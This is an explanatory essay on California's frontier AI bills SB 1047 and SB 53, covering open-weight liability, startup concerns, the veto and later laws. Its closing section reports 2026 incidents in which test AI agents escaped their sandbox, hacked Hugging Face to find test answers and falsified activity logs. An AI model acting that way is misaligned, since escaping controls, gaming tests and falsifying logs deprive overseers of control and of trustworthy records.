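Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, see who is using them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can block a user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. SB 1047 would have held both to the same duty of care, which extended to modified copies. A company that released weights would therefore have taken on a risk that depended on what strangers did with them for years afterwards. Since the company might earn little from the release, its lawyers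 could easily have advised against it. Startups and universities would then have had to pay for closed models or use older open ones.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on X that liability for other people's misuse would end open release. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was more concerned about universities, which cannot afford to train large models themselves. In an August 2024 Fortune column, she also warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. Li had a commercial interest too, as a founder of World Labs, a startup that a16z had funded.

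Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, objected to regulating models at all. He compared them to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate dangerous applications like the bomb. The comparison works less well for a model that could itself explain how to build a weapon, because misusing it would take little further engineering.

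### What the August version changed for open models

Li's worry about shutdowns did not apply to the August version, which only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled. A university could have kept running a model it had downloaded. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this limit a special exemption for open models. He thought it could be dangerous, because nobody could shut down every copy in an emergency.

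Under the full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Many summaries left out the compute threshold, which made the rule look more generous to the original developer than it was. At the efficiency and Lambda price used earlier to estimate the cost of a training run, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $40 million. If a company had spent $15 million on fine-tuning a covered model from Meta, the result would normally have remained a derivative of Meta's model, and Meta's duty of care would still have applied to it.

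Meta would have kept some responsibility even above both thresholds. Its safety protocol would have had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility of someone using the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

The rule mattered most for well-funded companies that wanted to build on Meta's work. It did little about the more likely danger that someone would cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Meta's main protection was the reasonable care standard, which it could have met by testing the model properly and having good reason to release it.

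Under SB 1047, if Meta's tests had found that a new model with its safeguards removed could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Meta could not have released the weights unless it could reduce the risk to a reasonable level. The bill's supporters wanted this result. If the tests had found no such danger, Meta could have released them.

The critics had a point about the difficult cases in between. A court would have compared Meta's precautions with those of other companies with similarly powerful models, and most of those companies kept their weights private and could monitor their users. Meta would also have had to take reasonable care to make the actions of modified copies traceable, as far as reasonably possible. If it had misjudged the risk, it could not have corrected the mistake by withdrawing the weights.

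The bill would have made it legally riskier to release a very large model openly than to keep it closed. Startups might then have lost access to the best American open models in later years. The bill would not have affected the open models they were using in 2024, since even Meta's largest fell below both thresholds. A startup that fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million would not have taken on a developer's duties.

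### Startups and threats to leave

Y Combinator, the roughly 140 startups that joined its letter, and a16z also feared wider effects. The largest developers might pass the cost of tests and audits on to their customers, or release models more slowly. Investors might avoid startups that hoped to train a covered model. These effects were plausible, but the critics did not estimate their size. The price increases would probably have been small, since a developer would have spread the cost of its audits over a model that had used more than $100 million of computing and served many customers.

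OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed instead. After the veto, CalChamber said the bill would have put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk."

Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The final text supports this, as its definition of a developer does not depend on location. If OpenAI had moved to Texas, it would have had the same duties unless it gave up its California customers. Wiener added that opponents had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law.

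This is a good answer to the threat to move a headquarters. Some founders might still have started companies elsewhere because they saw California as hostile, even if they were wrong about what the bill required. But a company choosing between states on legal grounds would have gained very little by leaving.

### The campaign for and against the bill

Eight of California's members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also wrote to Newsom against the bill. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described their intervention in a state bill as unusual and reported that they called the risks behind the bill "hypothetical". Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which gave the objection some authority. The description was accurate in 2024, since no AI model had caused anything close to a critical harm, but supporters wanted developers to take precautions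 before one did.

Those supporters included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would soon have been subject to the bill, backed it in late August. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The industry was therefore less united against the bill than the letters from investors and trade groups implied.

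Anthropic had the most influence on the final wording. In July it offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and Mowshowitz credited the company with many of the August changes, including the reasonable care standard. Anthropic had also asked that the state enforce the safety rules only after a catastrophe, but the final text let the attorney general seek an injunction before one occurred. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Amodei was not certain.

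### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how people used it.

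The second reason is close to Ng's argument. Its weakness is that the bill dealt with the worst that someone could do with a model. A company may use a model only to answer customers' questions, but thieves who steal the weights can use the same model to plan a cyberattack.

Most industry critics had complained that the bill might reach small companies, whereas Newsom's first reason for the veto was that it left out small models. A bill that met his objection might have covered many more startups. Newsom did warn about curtailing innovation, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he did not mention open-weight models, startups, developer liability or companies leaving the state in the message.

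On other points, Newsom sided with Wiener. The governor disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and refused to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Contrary to OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government, Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

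That day Newsom also announced that a group of experts would advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li was one of them. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders check those disclosures. Wiener used the report as a basis for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto.

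### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 makes developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but leaves out most of SB 1047's rules on what they must do about them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) differs from the August version of SB 1047 as follows:

| | SB 1047, August version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a new model | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
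| Harms in view | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | None |
| Shutdown | Required for copies under the developer's control | None |
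| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though the plan must describe the developer's use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty on a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Know-your-customer and shutdown rules | None |

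SB 53 also kept whistleblower protections and CalCompute, which again depends on state funding. The protections are narrower than in SB 1047 because the new provisions cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The law places no duties on Lambda's cloud business.

The law firm Latham & Watkins confirmed in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on developers. The absence of that liability removed most of the open-source objection. Meta would still have to publish a safety plan and a report on a new open-weight model if the model were large enough, but SB 53 would not make it liable for what someone later did with a modified copy. Lightly fine-tuning someone else's model also does not make a company a frontier developer, because the company must itself have used, or plan to use, more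 than 10^26 FLOP.

The revenue test protects startups more directly than SB 1047's cost test would have. A smaller developer that passes the compute threshold still has to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The penalties therefore don't reach companies that raise billions of dollars before they have much to sell. SB 1047 would have covered such a company as soon as it trained a big enough model.

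An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement in September 2025. Shortly before, Meta had launched a political fund in California, and a16z and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had backed another, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

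New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, also based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as described in American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Trump has tried to discourage state rules by executive order. Wiener argued in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

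### Did companies leave, and did open models dry up?

There has been no obvious exodus from California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office still described the state as home to many of the companies at the forefront of AI, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. This is a general description, not a count of companies, and it is only weak evidence against the predictions about SB 1047 because SB 53 costs developers much less. SB 1047 cannot explain why Lambda's planned data centre for Anthropic is in Texas, since the bill never became law and would have applied to clusters outside California anyway.

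Developers have also kept releasing open models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. OpenAI said the larger one took about 2.1 million H100-hours to train. That is roughly $4 million of computing at Lambda's 2024 price, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. In September 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that "countless" open models were available to download and that many came from overseas.

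Meta grew more cautious about open releases even without SB 1047. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that, for safety reasons, the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Companies can therefore have their own reasons to hold back their strongest models. No state has tried SB 1047's liability rules, so it is unknown whether they would have made companies hold back more.

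### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to outside software, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. About 700 AI agents took part, Mission Local reported, and some falsified parts of their own activity logs.

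The attack killed nobody, and the known damage was far below $500 million, so a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it is still hypothetical. But a model has now carried out a cyberattack without anyone telling it to, which is one of the routes to such a harm. Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation, a separate argument that the attack does not refute, though Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law.

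Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to have to report it under SB 53. Most of the law's categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for such tests might not exclude the falsified logs, but they would still have to demonstrate the higher risk.

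Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The attack fitted the bill's definition of a safety incident, which did not require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on Hugging Face did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, but that would have been hard to maintain about models that had escaped and hacked another company. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the models, but they were very probably large enough to be covered models under the bill.

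An earlier warning is less certain. OpenAI says it found out only after Hugging Face did, so the 72-hour reporting period might not have started until the attack was over. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, which might have started the period sooner. SB 1047's risk assessment before a model's first use would not have helped, because it did not apply to reasonable testing. The bill's cybersecurity and shutdown rules would have applied before training began, and an outside auditor would have had to check compliance with them in 2026.

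In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which gives some support to a16z's claim that the state already had ways to act. But Bonta could use these laws only after the attack, and he had to subpoena OpenAI for information. The complaint alleges that the company supplied little beyond what was already public, although it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
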